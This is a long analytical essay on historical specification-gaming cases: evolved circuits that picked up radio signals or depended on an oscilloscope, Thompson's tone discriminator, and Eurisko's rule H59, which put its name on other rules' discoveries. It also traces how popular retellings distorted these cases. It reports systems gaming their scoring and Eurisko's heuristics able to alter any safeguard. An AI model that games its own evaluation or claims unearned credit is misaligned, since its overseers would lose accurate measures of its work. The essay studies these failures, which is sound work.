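Bird and Layzell don't say how many circuits did this. They refer to "some circuits", so the familiar story of a single radio simplifies the result. They also don't say that the other ten runs all ended in radios. Those runs failed to meet the target, but a run could fail without producing a radio.

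Bird and Layzell introduce their explanation with "it seems", but then state the source of the signals as fact. They don't report switching off the PCs to see whether the output disappeared, and they don't give the frequency of the signals in the air. Their most detailed evidence is about how the circuits could have received a radio signal.

### The aerial and the hand test

A radio receiver needs an aerial, a piece of metal in which passing radio waves produce small voltages. The evolved circuits used the motherboard's printed copper tracks for this. Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, adds that the researchers identified one long track as the aerial after exhaustive testing.

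The circuits also needed a very high input impedance (resistance to a varying current), because a low one would have drained away the faint signal before the transistors could amplify it. The tracks that served as the aerial led to an open switch, which has an impedance of at least 100 megohms, about two million times the resistance of a closed one. The open switch was therefore part of the receiver, although a designer would treat it as a break in the wiring.

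Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance in many of the circuits that did not oscillate. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its steady output voltage rose and stayed high for as long as the person remained there. If the person was then earthed, so that any charge on the body could flow away, the voltage fell. The circuit behaved like an electrometer, which detects electric charge while drawing almost no current. This test shows that the circuits could respond to very weak electrical influences, but it doesn't establish that the fluctuating signals came from the PCs.

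"Radio" is therefore accurate in the narrow sense that the circuits received radio waves through an aerial and amplified them. The paper does not describe any circuit that tuned in to a station or played sound, and its abstract puts "radio" in quotation marks.

### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

The same paper reports two other ways in which evolved circuits depended on objects in the laboratory. Neither involved radio reception.

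The first dependence was on an oscilloscope and came from earlier work in which Layzell had evolved a NOT gate. The output of a NOT gate is high when its input is low, and vice versa. The search could use two transistors, a 2.8-volt supply and a connection to 0 volts. It found nothing useful for about 2,000 generations, then reached almost perfect performance within another 50. The best circuits scored around 133,000 out of a possible 140,000.

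The resulting gate did not use the 0-volt connection, so it had no obvious way to complete the circuit or bring its output down. Layzell found that the missing path ran through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output. The oscilloscope has an input impedance of 10 megohms, so it lets at most about 0.3 microamps through to 0 volts from a 2.8-volt supply. When he unplugged it, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell add that the circuit worked in a simulation with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, which confirms the explanation. They write of "circuits", but the 1998 report describes only one. A later gate, evolved with ten transistors available, didn't need the oscilloscope.

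Layzell replaced the transistors with others and got almost identical scores, so this dependence did not involve the finer properties of particular components. The gate did the job he wanted in the test, but the test conditions included a measuring instrument that he had not meant to be part of the circuit.

Some of the true oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering. Bird and Layzell attribute this to tiny, brief disturbances in the supply voltage.

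A further test showed that these oscillators didn't need power, heat or a signal from the iron. When the researchers loaded the circuit onto the motherboard again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off. Disconnecting the iron could stop an oscillation that was already running, but the circuit didn't need the iron to start.

The circuit oscillated only if the computer set its switches in the original order, even though other orders produced the same final settings. Bird and Layzell suggest that the original order left the circuit in some special initial condition, perhaps with charge stored in a particular place. A disturbance in the supply could have knocked the circuit out of the resulting state, which would explain why reloading restored the oscillation.

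### Specification gaming or a new sensor

The radio fits the definition of specification gaming closely, whereas the tone discriminator did what Thompson wanted. Layzell wanted a circuit that would generate a 25 kHz signal, and the radio circuits scored well on his formula without generating one. They also show how the formula could rank circuits in the wrong order. In the table above, the amplifier scores 2.79 and the off-target oscillator scores 1.30, even though only the oscillator produces its own signal. The formula is therefore hackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define.

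This case involves both sources of error that Dharna and colleagues distinguish, the score and the surroundings, so it is less clear which to blame. Changing the score to require a longer test or a minimum amplitude of 100 millivolts for the frequency reward would have excluded the radios. A metal enclosure that blocked radio waves might have excluded them without changing the score. However, longer tests slow the search, and a high minimum amplitude could deny credit to weak early oscillators.

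Bird and Layzell were more interested in the radio as an example of how a new sense organ can arise. They compared it to the bones of the mammalian middle ear, which descend from bones that supported the gills and jaws of earlier animals. In both cases, a part that had one function, or none, came to detect something new. The motherboard had no radio sensor until the search assembled one from copper tracks, switches and transistors.

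Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in a comparable way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of ferrous sulphate solution in which iron threads grew between platinum electrodes as current flowed. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more threads to grow. In about half a day he trained one such system to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although no part of it had been designed to respond to sound.

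Bird and Layzell use the two devices to argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a truly new sensor in a simulation. A programmer has to decide in advance which features of the world to include and how each can affect the simulated device. If Layzell had simulated his transistors, he would have had no reason to include the emissions of the computer running the program, so no circuit could have used them. The argument is persuasive for signals the programmer leaves out entirely, but weaker as a general claim about novelty, since the interactions included in a rich simulation may have effects its programmer did not foresee.

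The researchers kept this favourable view of the result. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues presented the radio and Pask's device to artists as models for interactive works that could behave in new ways. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird called the radio an "intuition pump", Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment. The result still counts as specification gaming, because the definition depends on what Layzell wanted when he wrote the score, which was an oscillator.

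Some of the language in the 2002 paper could suggest a mind. It describes the radio and Pask's device as "epistemically autonomous" and says that the radio determined its own "knowledge of" the world. Bird and Layzell define the first phrase narrowly, to mean that a device is not limited to the information channels its experimenter specified. They attribute the radio to a search that rewarded amplifiers. They do not say that the circuit cheated; that word appears in Graham-Rowe's article, which came out three months after the conference.

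## How the two circuits were exaggerated and merged

Magazines soon covered both Sussex circuits, and later writers often relied on those articles instead of the conference papers. Davidson's article on the tone discriminator appeared in *New Scientist* in November 1997. Taubes (1998) visited Sussex and interviewed Thompson, then described the work in *Evolving A Conscious Machine* for *Discover*.

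Three web articles spread the story further. Adam Marczyk covered the circuit in a 2004 survey of genetic algorithms for the Talk.Origins Archive, a website about the dispute between creationists and biologists. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) is a full-length popular account. Andrew Maddox wrote a shorter one, *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, for a Darwin website at Christ's College, Cambridge. The table compares four details across these accounts.

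| Account | Cells in use | Effect of disabling the unconnected cells | Output around generation 1,400 | How the circuit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 32 | Small defects for some, severe ones for one cell | Mostly high for one tone, mostly low for the other | Not yet known |
| Taubes | 32 | Performance changes | Not mentioned | Several possible effects |
| Marczyk | 37 | The circuit stops working | Not mentioned | "Thompson has no idea" |
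| Damn Interesting | 37 | Disabling any one destroys the ability to tell the tones apart | Success rate of "more than 50%" | No one knew |
| Maddox | 37 | Not mentioned | Right "about half the time" | The team couldn't work it out |

### Thirty-two cells become 37

Taubes gives the same total as Thompson's paper, 32 cells, and adds that Thompson could hold the other 68 of the hundred at a constant voltage without affecting the circuit. Taubes includes the unconnected cells in the 32, which supports reading Thompson's diagram the same way. Davidson lists the unconnected cells separately, as five in addition to the 32, for a total of 37.

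On the most natural reading, the paper contradicts the figure of 37. The error matters little, because a circuit of 37 cells would be almost as surprising as one of 32, but it helps show where a writer got the story. Someone working only from Thompson's paper would have no reason to write 37, so a writer who gives that figure probably took it from Davidson's article or something based on it. *Evolving Circuits* (2007), a forum post by an engineer who had been looking at Thompson's work, still gives 32. Some recent accounts say "fewer than 40", which is true either way.

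In August 2005, a blog post made Marczyk's words look like Davidson's. In *The New Scientist Breaks My Brain*, the blogger theweaselking quoted part of Marczyk's paragraph and put Davidson's name and the *New Scientist* page numbers underneath. The blogger had not seen the article and asked readers to find the rest of it. A reader of the post would think that the sentence "Thompson has no idea" came from a journalist who had interviewed Thompson, but Marczyk wrote it seven years after Davidson's article.

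The circuit's claimed advantage over human designs also grew. Thompson's paper says only that a human would probably need significantly more silicon. He told Taubes that a human-designed chip would need 10 to 100 times as many cells, or else a clock. In Marczyk's version, the circuit uses far fewer cells than anything a human engineer could have designed. None of the three accounts cites a circuit that a human designed under the same restrictions.

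### Small defects become total failure

In Thompson's tests, the only essential unconnected cell was the one at the bottom right. Disabling one of the unconnected cells at the top left caused stray pulses or a slight delay, but the circuit still distinguished the tones.

Marczyk writes that the circuit stops working if the five cells lose their power supply. Thompson's paper doesn't describe cutting the power to individual cells. The phrase may come from Thompson's suggestion that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring. Still, Marczyk is describing the loss of all five cells together, including the one at the bottom right, so the circuit would at least have worked very badly.

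Damn Interesting goes further and says that the chip lost its ability to discriminate the tones when Thompson disabled "any one of them". The paper contradicts this. The exaggeration also misleads readers about what the cells do, because if losing any one of them stopped the circuit from working, a reader would naturally look to those five cells to explain how it works. Thompson and Layzell later found that the cells help to tune the delays of signals passing nearby, and one would expect a circuit whose delays are slightly off to make small errors.

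Later retellings were not always less accurate than earlier ones. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) calls some apparently unnecessary parts of the circuit "essential to its correct performance", which fits the paper, because an output with stray pulses is not quite correct. Other recent writers, on discussion forums, still say that the whole circuit fails.

### "Mostly high" becomes half right

Thompson wrote that at generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone. He was describing the output voltage during a tone, not how often the circuit identified the tone correctly.

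Suppose, for illustration, that the output was at 5 volts for 80% of each 1 kHz burst and 20% of each 10 kHz burst, and at 0 volts otherwise. Its average would be 4 volts during the 1 kHz bursts and 1 volt during the 10 kHz bursts. Averaging the voltage over each half-second burst and checking whether the result was above or below 2.5 volts would identify all ten bursts correctly.

Damn Interesting turned the description into a success rate, which it said had risen to "more than 50%" for either tone by generation 1,400. "Mostly" in the original description meant more than half of the time within a burst, but the new figure refers to more than half of the bursts.

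Maddox then writes that by about generation 1,500 the circuit could tell the signals apart "about half the time". The test used equal numbers of the two tones, so random guessing would also be right about half the time, as would the best circuit in the first random generation, which output 5 volts whatever the input. Maddox presents the figure as a stage in the circuit's improvement, but if it were true, the circuit would have been no better at the task than that first one.

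Maddox probably worked from Damn Interesting or from a source that both used. Both articles go on to discuss NASA's evolved antennas and spacecraft electronics that work around radiation damage, then warn of a hidden "gene" that might cause a disaster. Both also misdescribe the hardware. Thompson used a hundred cells in one corner of a chip that had 4,096. Damn Interesting describes a chip with only a hundred cells, and in Maddox's article this becomes a "chip of 100 FPGAs".

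### The explained circuit remains a mystery

By 1999, Thompson and Layzell could explain all of the circuit except the physical effect behind the timing. Yet in 2004 Marczyk, citing Davidson, wrote in the present tense that Thompson had no idea how the circuit worked. Marczyk was repeating, without embellishment, a statement that was true when Davidson published it but had since gone out of date. In 2007, Damn Interesting wrote that no one had "the foggiest notion" and did not mention Thompson and Layzell's analysis.

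Readers could also learn of this progress from the 2002 radio paper, where Bird and Layzell summarised the 1999 analysis. They wrote that the timing relied on a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance, that changed the delays along the circuit's internal paths depending on the input frequency.

Some recent forum posts err in the other direction, presenting possible explanations as established. One user writes that the evolved circuits "weren't much of a mystery" and explains them by inductive coupling and glitches in the power supply. Another says that Thompson's experiments showed that the circuit exploited interference from neighbouring cells. Thompson had suggested such effects only as possibilities, and he and Layzell had not established what caused the timing.

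### The spoken words "go" and "stop"

Several retellings add that Thompson taught the circuit to tell the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart. His 1997 paper reports no test with speech. Marczyk cites Davidson for the claim, and Taubes also writes that "in a follow-up experiment" Thompson evolved a chip that could distinguish the two words. Taubes had talked with Thompson at length, so the experiment probably took place. But Taubes gives no score, cell count or number of generations, and does not say whether the chip could recognise the words in more than one voice.

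Later writers filled these gaps. Marczyk describes a voice-recognition circuit that uses only 37 logic gates, and says that Thompson succeeded first with the tones and then with the words, all within 3,000 generations. The 37 gates belong to the tone discriminator, which still produced occasional spikes until about generation 4,100. According to Damn Interesting, the tones took just over 4,000 generations and the words a few hundred more. The paper supports neither figure for the words.

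Marczyk's version merges two experiments by the same researcher, which makes the result sound much more impressive. The tone discriminator had to separate two regular square waves, one with ten times the frequency of the other. A spoken word is far more complicated, and no two people say it exactly the same way.

Thompson eventually co-authored a paper on circuits that recognise spoken commands, *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020). The team evolved the circuits and used them to switch a robot between behaviours by voice. They worked on an array of 256 configurable transistors made in Heidelberg, not on Thompson's old FPGA, so these circuits cannot be the ones that Taubes described more than twenty years earlier.

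### The radio loses the ten oscillators

Retellings of the radio experiment began to simplify it within months. McAuley (2002) described it to an email discussion list on 7 October, in *genetic algorith evolves a radio*. McAuley correctly says that the researchers rewarded oscillation and got it from a circuit that picked up oscillations from elsewhere. But McAuley mentions only one circuit and leaves out the ten runs that produced real oscillators, so a reader would conclude that the search had failed.

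Other short notices, based on *New Scientist*, gave the circuit or the program a personality. *Sine o' the times*, a humorous post on ScienceBlog.com, calls the transistors "mischievous" and credits them with "clever sloth". Few readers would take that literally, but the post also wrongly places the aerial on "a nearby circuit board", when the circuits had used copper tracks on their own board. A reader's contribution to the Foresight Institute's *Automated engineering reinvents radio* says that the program generated a radio instead of designing an oscillator "as it was told to do". This makes the program sound disobedient, but Layzell had told it what he wanted only through a formula for scoring circuits, which it applied exactly.

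The blogger Anand changed the goal by writing that two people at Sussex wanted a circuit to "produce sound". The target was 25 kHz, which is too high for people to hear, and the output went to a frequency converter, not a loudspeaker.

The 2004 Salon article describes the outcome more accurately, since it mentions that a few circuits did produce a steady output at a steady frequency. It then reduces the radios to one circuit and says that this circuit "cheated", the word Graham-Rowe had used two years before. Layzell told Salon that he felt a mixture of respect and humour, as when "a child solves a common problem in an original way". He was describing his own reaction, and the comparison doesn't imply that the circuit understood the problem.

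Salon also describes the computer's hum passing through the circuit and "into the attached oscilloscope", which suggests that the oscilloscope gave a false reading. The high score came from the frequency converter, and the researchers discovered with the oscilloscope that the signal was unstable.

Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits the experiment to "a team from Duke University". Duke's website hosts a copy of the paper, but the title page lists the authors' addresses at the University of Sussex and Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol. The article describes the motherboard and its ten transistors correctly, but it says that "in the end" the algorithm produced radios and omits the successful runs.

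That omission misled at least one commenter under the article, who reasoned that a circuit acting as an aerial would always appear long before a true oscillator, and that evolution would then discard every other design. This is a sensible inference from Hackaday's account, but half of Layzell's runs ended in oscillators. Another commenter called the result "classic specification gaming" and blamed a score that rewarded frequency without rewarding consistency. It was specification gaming, but the formula did reward a consistent frequency, over a test that lasted only 2 milliseconds.

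By 2026 a forum user remembered an algorithm that had to build an oscillator from the fewest possible components and succeeded with "a single wire", which picked up stray radio signals. The paper contradicts this version. The real circuits also needed transistors to amplify the signal and switches to connect them, and Layzell's formula did not reward using fewer parts. The single wire makes a neater story because the trick follows almost directly from the rule.

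### How one circuit turns into the other

Another user replied that the single-wire story sounded apocryphal, then described a paper about a frequency discriminator whose unconnected cells affected its output. The exaggeration had made a true story hard to believe, and the user replaced it with the one about the discriminator.

A commenter on another forum needed a source for an evolved radio they had mentioned. They found Marczyk's article and reported that the circuit "wasn't a radio, but a voice-recognition circuit". Both circuits exist, so the original memory may well have been correct. The commenter replaced it with a passage that attributed the tone discriminator's cells to a speech recogniser and described it as an unsolved mystery.

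Other posts combine the two circuits. In a discussion of wireless chips designed by AI, one user recalled a circuit that kept time without a clock, using an unfinished section and "RF [radio frequency] reflection or something very similar". The user added that removing this dead-end section broke the design. The missing clock and the dead-end section match Thompson's circuit, and other users traced the story to his research. But Thompson's paper doesn't mention reflected radio waves, and the user may have been half-remembering the radio.

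The two circuits are easy to confuse. Both experiments took place at Sussex, Layzell worked on both circuits, and *New Scientist* covered both. In each case, a search worked on physical hardware, the task involved a frequency measured in kilohertz, and the resulting circuit used electrical effects that designers normally try to exclude. The tone discriminator had also shown that evolution could build a timing mechanism from stray physical properties, and Layzell wanted to know whether evolution could do the same with transistors. Bird and Layzell therefore describe the tone discriminator a few paragraphs before they introduce the oscillator task.

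Four years before the radio paper appeared, Taubes explained electromagnetic coupling in Thompson's story by writing that cells on the chip could "in effect, broadcast radio signals between themselves". The analogy described a very local influence, but a reader could easily remember it as a claim that the chip contained a radio.

Taubes also reports that some of Thompson's circuits came to depend on the personal computer that ran the search. At a public demonstration, Thompson changed the program slightly and a circuit stopped working. So a retelling in which one of Thompson's circuits responds to a nearby computer may have a factual basis. But Taubes doesn't identify the circuits, or say whether the computer influenced them through the air or through the connecting cables. Thompson's paper reports no such dependence for the tone discriminator.

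### Whether the tone discriminator is specification gaming

Merging the two circuits is most misleading when someone uses the story to explain how objectives go wrong, because the circuits had different problems. The tone discriminator scored well and did what Thompson wanted, so it was not a case of specification gaming.

The circuit could still count as reward hacking if the goal is defined more broadly. Someone who buys a tone detector expects it to work on any copy of the chip, in a warm room as well as a cool one. Thompson's formula didn't measure performance on other chips or at other temperatures, and the circuit earned its score without meeting either requirement. A conventional design would do better on this broader goal, so with that design as the reference, the circuit could meet Laidlaw's definition. Thompson called this lack of robustness "the outstanding problem" with giving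 evolution a free hand.

This argument depends on a goal that Thompson left for later work. An engineer who ran the same search to design a commercial product would have more reason to say the score left something out.

Retellings make the case for gaming look stronger by exaggerating how fragile the circuit was. Taubes writes about Thompson's circuits in general, saying that they failed if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if he loaded them onto another chip of the same type. But the tone discriminator worked perfectly across a 10-degree range, and outside that range its output was wrong only a small fraction of the time. According to a recent forum post, it worked only on one exact patch of silicon, but it lost only about 7% of its fitness when Thompson moved it to another patch.

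The claim about other chips has a partial basis in the original paper, where Thompson asks whether the circuit would "no longer work" on a nominally identical chip. He was posing a question to investigate, not reporting a finding. Taubes may have heard about later results, since by 1998 Thompson was evolving circuits on five chips at once, some of them the equivalent of factory seconds. Thompson and Layzell reported only that the tone discriminator performed worse on a second chip. Damn Interesting's statement that it "did not work reliably" on other chips is closer to that result than Taubes's account is.

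The problem is better described as poor generalisation, which machine learning researchers would call overfitting. The circuit did its job under the test conditions and did it less well under others. The radio circuits did not do their job even during the test, on the original motherboard and at the original temperature. They scored well as oscillators while relaying signals from elsewhere.

The two problems also need different remedies. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, which addressed the tone discriminator's weakness. Testing on ten motherboards would not have excluded the radios if the boards had all stood beside the same computers. Layzell needed a longer test, a higher minimum amplitude or a shielded room. A longer test would not have made Thompson's circuit work better on a second chip, because it would still have measured only the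 first.

Until Thompson adjusted the scoring formula, circuits in his experiment could earn a small score by copying their input. This was the experiment's one clear case of specification gaming, and Marczyk, Damn Interesting and Maddox all leave it out.

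## Eurisko's rule that credited itself

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, reported that his program Eurisko once produced a rule that earned an almost perfect score by adding its own name to the credits for other discoveries. This is the best-known story about Eurisko, but Lenat told it in one paragraph and printed neither the rule's code nor a log of the run. He published much less evidence than Thompson and Layzell, whose measurements anyone can compare with later versions of their stories.

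Lenat had earlier written AM, a program that explored mathematics using a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Eurisko could study and change its own heuristics. The main account of how it worked is Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

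### Units, tasks and worth

Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, a record divided into named slots. A unit could represent prime numbers, a weapon in a game or a heuristic. Its Worth slot held a score from 0 to 1,000. Its MyCreator slot held the name of the person who had typed the unit in or the heuristic that had made it. A heuristic's conditions and actions were spread over many slots, each with a few lines of Lisp code. Because heuristics were also units, one heuristic could edit another the same way it edited a mathematical function.

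The program chose its work from an agenda, a list of tasks with ratings and reasons. It took the task with the highest rating, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant and recorded what happened. In a log that Lenat (1981) saved on 20 March, an early task, rated 825, was to find examples of perfect squares. The program had no recorded results from squaring numbers, so it added a task to collect some and found 200. It then returned to the first task, now rated 412, and found 200 perfect squares.

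In that log, each task that the program labels "promising" has a CreditTo entry that names one or more heuristics. The entry for the first perfect-squares task names H7, and the entry for the task of collecting results names H10. Some entries name two heuristics, apparently because one proposed the task and another filled in its details.

The heuristics wrote these entries themselves. H1, for example, proposed more specialised versions of operations that were only occasionally useful. Its code added a task to the agenda with the words CreditTo and H1 attached. The name was ordinary text in the code, so a heuristic could credit itself without any concept of itself.

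Credit could also count against a heuristic. Lenat abbreviated one rule as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". After a task had created new units, this rule checked the heuristics credited with them and deleted any that had a worth of 175 or less and whose results had all led nowhere.

A heuristic's worth affected what the program did next. When H1 proposed a task, it set the rating by averaging its own worth with that of the operation concerned. It used a similar average to score a conjecture:

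worth of conjecture = average of c and [average of worth(H1) and worth(f)]

Here f is the operation the conjecture is about, and c is a score for how close the share of valuable results from f is to one in ten. Suppose c is 600 and f has a worth of 500. If H1 has a worth of 700, the inner average and the conjecture's worth are both 600. If H1 has a worth of 1,000, the inner average is 750 and the conjecture's worth rises to 675, although the evidence is the same.

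It is less clear how a heuristic gained worth from a successful discovery. Lenat says such scores reflected how compact a unit was, how little computer time it wasted and how many useful analogies and changes came from it, but he gives no formula. The researcher Derek Sleeman heard Lenat speak in May 1983 and still had to ask, in an email, how the program assigned credit and blame, which he called "clearly critical for your system" (Sleeman, 1983).

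### An invented rule that signs other rules' work

Suppose a program runs four useful heuristics overnight, each with a starting worth of 500. Whenever a new unit proves valuable, every heuristic listed in that unit's credit slot gains 40 points. Each of the four creates three valuable units, so each gains 120 points and finishes at 620.

A random edit produces a fifth heuristic, S, which also starts at 500. After every task, S searches for new units with a high worth and adds "S" to their credit slots. It creates nothing, but by morning its name is on all twelve valuable units, so it gains 12 × 40 = 480 points and finishes at 980.

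If there are n useful heuristics and each creates m valuable units, each gains 40m points and S gains 40mn, so S's lead grows with the number of useful heuristics. Splitting the 40 points equally between the two names on each unit would help a little, but S would still finish at 740 and each useful heuristic at 560.

S also isn't blamed for failures, because it signs only units that have already scored well. A heuristic that signed every new unit would share the blame for those that failed. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that S was the best heuristic in the program. They would find the mistake only by asking whether the twelve units would have existed without S.

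### Lenat's account of H59

Lenat calls the real rule H59 and says it was one of the first heuristics Eurisko made. Its worth quickly reached 999, which excited him, but at first he could not tell what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers". Lenat writes "we" throughout, so colleagues may have seen this too, but he doesn't name any.

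He found this kind of behaviour hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. Elsewhere in the paper, he reports that Eurisko damaged the Lisp system it ran on by overwriting some of that system's basic data.

H59 fits the definition of specification gaming. Lenat wanted worth to identify useful heuristics, and H59 got nearly the highest possible score, though he mentions nothing that it contributed. In Dharna and colleagues' terms, the program's environment gave H59 too much freedom. Lenat fixed this by restricting what heuristics could change, and he does not report changing how Eurisko calculated worth.

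The rule's number, H59, is weak evidence against Lenat's account. In the March 1981 log, his program names each new heuristic after the one it came from, such as H1-1 or H1-2. H59 looks more like the name of a heuristic that someone typed in, though Lenat may have renamed the rule or changed the naming system. The number may also help to date the episode. Lenat and his colleagues added H61, H62 and H63 by hand for a war game, probably around June 1981. If they numbered heuristics in order, H59 already existed by then.

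### The rule that condemned machine-made rules

Lenat follows the story of H59 with one he considers even stranger. Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. "Luckily", he writes, this heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem.

The journal received the paper in August 1982. The 1983 paper is the earliest known telling of either story, but Lenat had written about Eurisko before and may have told either one earlier.

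Eurisko had the features required to produce such a rule. MyCreator recorded whether a person or a heuristic had made a unit, so a heuristic could pick out the machine-made ones, and Eurisko routinely deleted poor heuristics. It also wasn't absurd to rate machine-made heuristics poorly, since Lenat says his early attempts to generate them almost always gave useless results.

The rule was itself machine-made, so it met its own condition for deletion. The number of other heuristics deleted before it would depend on the order. If the program deleted twenty machine-made heuristics, including this one, in random order, it would on average delete nine or ten others first. Lenat says only that the rule was "one of the first" to go, so a version in which it deleted itself before any other would be neater than his account. He doesn't give the rule's name or score, or say how many others it removed.

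### A cheat, a virus and a mind of its own

The journalist George Johnson interviewed Lenat and retold the story of H59 a year after the paper appeared, in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). His version leaves out the rule's number and the protected code. A wiki page on the discussion site LessWrong gives an even shorter version.

| Account | What the rule signed | Where it put its name | Result |
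|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat | New conjectures with a high worth | Among the discoverers | Worth of 999 |
| Johnson | New concepts with the highest worth | In their My Creator slots | Worth kept rising |
| LessWrong | Other useful heuristics | As their creator | The program used the rule more often |

Lenat's original report does not name the slot. The detail is plausible, and Johnson may have learned it from Lenat or worked it out from the paper, since his article reproduces a simplified unit from that paper. Changing conjectures to concepts makes little difference to the story, because Eurisko stored both as units.

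LessWrong's change from Lenat's "conjectures" to "heuristics" matters more, because it implies that the rule took credit for rules like itself. LessWrong also places the episode among the nights when Eurisko was designing fleets for the war game. Lenat describes it in a different part of the paper, about using Eurisko to study heuristics.

The claim that the program used the rule more often is also missing from Lenat's account of H59, though other parts of the paper make it likely, since Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher worth, all else being equal. But Lenat does not report that H59 displaced better heuristics or spoiled any results.

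Johnson writes that the heuristic "in effect, had learned how to cheat". Dropping "in effect" from a retelling makes the cheating sound intentional. In Lenat's account, Eurisko made the rule and the scoring system rewarded it, which didn't require the rule to learn anything or to represent what Lenat wanted.

LessWrong says that some of the heuristics "resembled viruses", but H59 spread only its name, not copies of itself as a virus does. It was more like a parasite, because it benefited from work done elsewhere in the program. That comparison is also slightly inaccurate if it implies harm to the host, since Lenat doesn't say that other heuristics lost credit when H59 added its name.

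A rule writing its own name is poor evidence that Eurisko was self-aware, though the phrase "mind of its own" in Johnson's title could suggest that it was. Lenat had programmed another rule, H1, to write its name every time it proposed a task. H59 differed in that it put its name on discoveries it had not made.

### The recovered code and logs

For forty years, outsiders could not examine Eurisko. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that nobody had published the source code or reproduced the program. Lenat said in later life that he had not kept a copy.

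A copy of Eurisko had survived in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame, the programmer who found it, explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected Lenat's files until his death in 2023. That November, White_Flame was rereading Lenat's thesis, which names the files that made up AM. Searching for those names led White_Flame to Lenat's directory, which also contained Eurisko.

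Another user then got the program working in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat wrote it for. White_Flame reports that this took "almost no changes". seveno4 explains how to compile and start the program in notes included with *EURISKO*, a public copy of the code.

Lenat's run logs in the same archive show that the credit system was real and that H59 would not have needed much new code. A second log, which Lenat (1981) saved on 24 March, contains more of H1's code, including a test for results with a high worth. H1 therefore already had code to recognise valuable results and to write its own name in a credit entry. H59 needed to do both, but with conjectures it had not produced.

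The program also edited its heuristics in ways that could have combined such parts. It often chose a slot at random and changed a word, a number or a condition in it. On 20 March it replaced H1 with H1-2 in the formula for a conjecture's worth, so the new heuristic averaged in H1-2's score instead of H1's. In both logs, Eurisko also reports swapping a name in the slot that contains H1's credit instruction, but the code printed underneath still credits H1.

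These edits could change even the Worth slot. In the early tasks in the two logs, the program directly changed the worth of six new units, in one case from 300 to 26. All six changes lowered the unit's worth, so none of them is an example of a unit gaining worth this way.

The log from 24 March does contain an inflated rating. Eurisko recorded the same conjecture about H5 six times, under six names. It then gave the task of specialising H5 the maximum rating of 1,000, citing the first of these "and 15 other reasons". A single conjecture of the same kind about H1 had led to a rating of 709. The program seems to have counted repeated reasons as additional support, so it could overrate a task even if no rule falsely credited itself.

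None of this confirms that H59 existed. H59 does not appear in the opening tasks of either log, where the original heuristics have much lower numbers. Lenat also ran Eurisko on Xerox machines, and logs from those may never have reached the Stanford archive. White_Flame's announcement and seveno4's notes don't mention H59 or report that anyone has reproduced the episode.

Someone could partly test the story by running the recovered program many times and looking for heuristics that credit themselves with units they did not help to create. Finding one would show that Eurisko could produce a rule like H59, but the score of 999 and the order of events would still depend on Lenat's word. Finding none would prove little, because the edits are random and the surviving code may include the protection that Lenat added afterwards.

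## Eurisko's Traveller victories and the evidence for them

Lenat's other famous story about Eurisko is easier to check than H59 because other people witnessed part of it. In July 1981 he won a war-game tournament with a fleet of imaginary spaceships he had designed with the program. By his account, he won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. The first victory is well documented, but most claims about the program's part in it originally came from Lenat.

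### A fleet for a trillion credits

Trillion Credit Squadron is part of the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller. Traveller's publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran the tournaments at the Origins games convention. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships. About 200 pages of rules set the price of each component and its effects on the rest of the ship. Thicker armour, for example, protects a ship better but makes it less agile.

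In *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete asked other Traveller players about the tournaments, and one quoted the entry rules for 1981. The rules capped the level of technology and allowed each fleet 200 pilots. They also required the fleet as a whole to be able to make an interstellar jump of a set length and collect fuel from a gas giant.

Two fleets then exchanged fire in rounds. Players chose which ships to put in the front line, which to hold in reserve and what to shoot at. Lenat calls most of the battles tactically trivial, because the designs of the two fleets decided the result. Designing a fleet was difficult because each ship involved about 50 choices and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships.

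Lenat typed in 146 concepts for the game, such as weapon and damage. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun. Most of the other entrants brought similar fleets, and the game's designers had concluded from a computer model that about twenty giant ships would be best.

Eurisko varied the number, size and weapons of the ships, discarded illegal fleets and simulated battles between the others. After each battle it compared the two fleets, formed general rules that would have favoured the winner, and checked those rules against records of earlier battles. When one fleet beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first, the program kept them all, lowered their worth slightly, and tried a very different design.

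Fleets with more ships, each smaller and more heavily armoured, tended to win. The program also produced a more general heuristic of choosing a value near, but not at, the extreme. The 1981 fleet therefore had 96 ships when the rules allowed 100.

### The 1981 fleet

A full list of these ships survives. Munn, Clark and colleagues discussed it in *HG Starships*, on a Traveller mailing list, in 1995. The roles in the table come partly from Pete, who matched the ships to Lenat's descriptions.

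| Class | Number | Size in tons | Agility | Probable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Main battle line |
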